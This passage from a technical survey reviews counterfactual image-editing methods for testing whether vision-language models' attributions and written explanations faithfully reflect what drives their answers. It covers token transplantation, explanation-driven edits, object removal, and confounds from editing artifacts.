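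Each pair also came with a simple question about the edit, such as "Is the traffic light red?" In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged an unsafe photo safe, it still answered the simple question correctly. So the same tokens can determine one answer without changing another, and an attribution method could be right to rank them high for the simple question and low for the safety judgment.

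A transplanted token may carry more than the content of its own patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. The researchers took the middle-layer vector of object A from a two-object image and put it at the position of the same object in a one-object image. Object A was already there, so a vector describing only that object should have left the count at one. The model's answer changed to two, so the vector evidently carried information about the whole image. High recovery therefore shows that a token's vector matters at that layer, but not that the model needed the image patch at that position.

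### Tests of written explanations

Several recent studies use edited images to test models' written explanations of their own answers rather than token rankings. An explanation that mentions a racket's strings doesn't show which tokens represent them or how much each contributes to the answer. It can also be unfaithful even if an attribution method ranks the tokens correctly.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), a model answers a question about an image and explains its answer. An image editor then alters one of the visual features mentioned in the explanation, and the model answers and explains again. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edit. On 120 examples, the pass rate ranged from 43.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

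This first version assumed that changing a cited feature must change the output in a predictable way. That assumption is too strong when the image contains redundant evidence. If a model's explanation for recognizing a car cites its headlights, tires and windshield, removing the headlights should not change the answer. The expanded version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), accepts an unchanged answer when enough other evidence remains, as long as the new explanation no longer cites the missing feature. On 300 image-question pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 and five open-weight models scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

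The scores depend partly on the language model that extracts the features and judges the results. In the 2025 study, switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Qwen3-235B in this role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555 with the same image editor. Human checks in the 2026 study mostly supported the automatic judgments. Two annotators agreed on 88 of 100 cases, and the automatic judgment matched theirs in 83 of those 88.

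*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) erases a small object from each image by inpainting, without first asking the model what it relied on. The pipeline rejects an edited image if more than 20% of the pixels changed or less than half of the change falls on the object. Of 14,000 candidate images, 5,307 passed. The researchers then correlated the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities with whether its explanation mentioned the object.

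Across eight open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the model explained its answer afterward, and 0.20 and 0.13 when it reasoned first and then answered. So explanations tend to mention the objects that influence the answer, but the link is weak. A cruder score counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the object. Every model scored above 0.85 on this measure because few answers changed.

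The same image pairs could test attribution methods. Researchers could add up the attribution scores on an object's tokens and correlate the total with how much the answer shifts when the object is removed, instead of checking whether the explanation mentions the object. A faithful method should give higher totals to objects whose removal shifts the answer more, except when other parts of the photo provide the same evidence.

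### Traces, context and the chosen contrast

Image editors change more than researchers ask them to. To measure the effect of these unintended changes, the object-removal study had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything. It scored the shift in answer probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Image reproduced | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
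| Answers first: average shift | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Answers first: changed answers | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasons first: average shift | 0.079 | 0.138 |
| Reasons first: changed answers | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Editing artifacts alone don't explain the effect of removing an object, as the researchers say, but they can be a large part of it. Reproducing the image caused 36% as much shift as removing an object when the model answered before reasoning, and 57% as much when it reasoned first. Differences in the written reasoning may account for some of the second figure. Without this control, a study could attribute to an object an effect that comes mostly from the editing.

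Automatic checks catch only some bad edits. A manual review of 141 examples from the same study found that 87.9% had a correct edit and description. The 2026 version of explanation-driven testing accepts an edit even if almost 30% of the pixels outside the target region changed, which is a loose limit for testing whether one feature matters. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied only the edited region into the original photo, which keeps the rest of the photo unchanged but can leave a visible seam around the region.

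Even a technically perfect edit can make a scene improbable. If a teapot replaces the glove on a player's hand, the model may keep its old answer because a teapot is unlikely there. Removing the glove also changes the context, since the player's hand then looks oddly posed. Edits that suit the scene, such as replacing a fork with a knife, reduce this problem but make the two images harder to tell apart.

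An edit also reveals only the tokens that carry the contrast the researchers chose. Transplanting tokens between images of a red car and a blue car can find the tokens that carry the color. To answer "What color is the car?", the model also needs to recognize the car, but the tokens that identify it as a car may be nearly the same in both runs, so transplanting them would not change the answer. A second edit that replaces the red car with a red truck could find those tokens.

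The same limit applies when researchers vary the text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps a recolored image fixed and compares a prompt that asks about the picture with one that asks about general knowledge. The comparison can show which internal components help the model choose between the two answers. But when the image comes before the prompt, as in LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens are identical in both runs, so transplanting them from one run to the other would change nothing, even if the answer depended on them completely.
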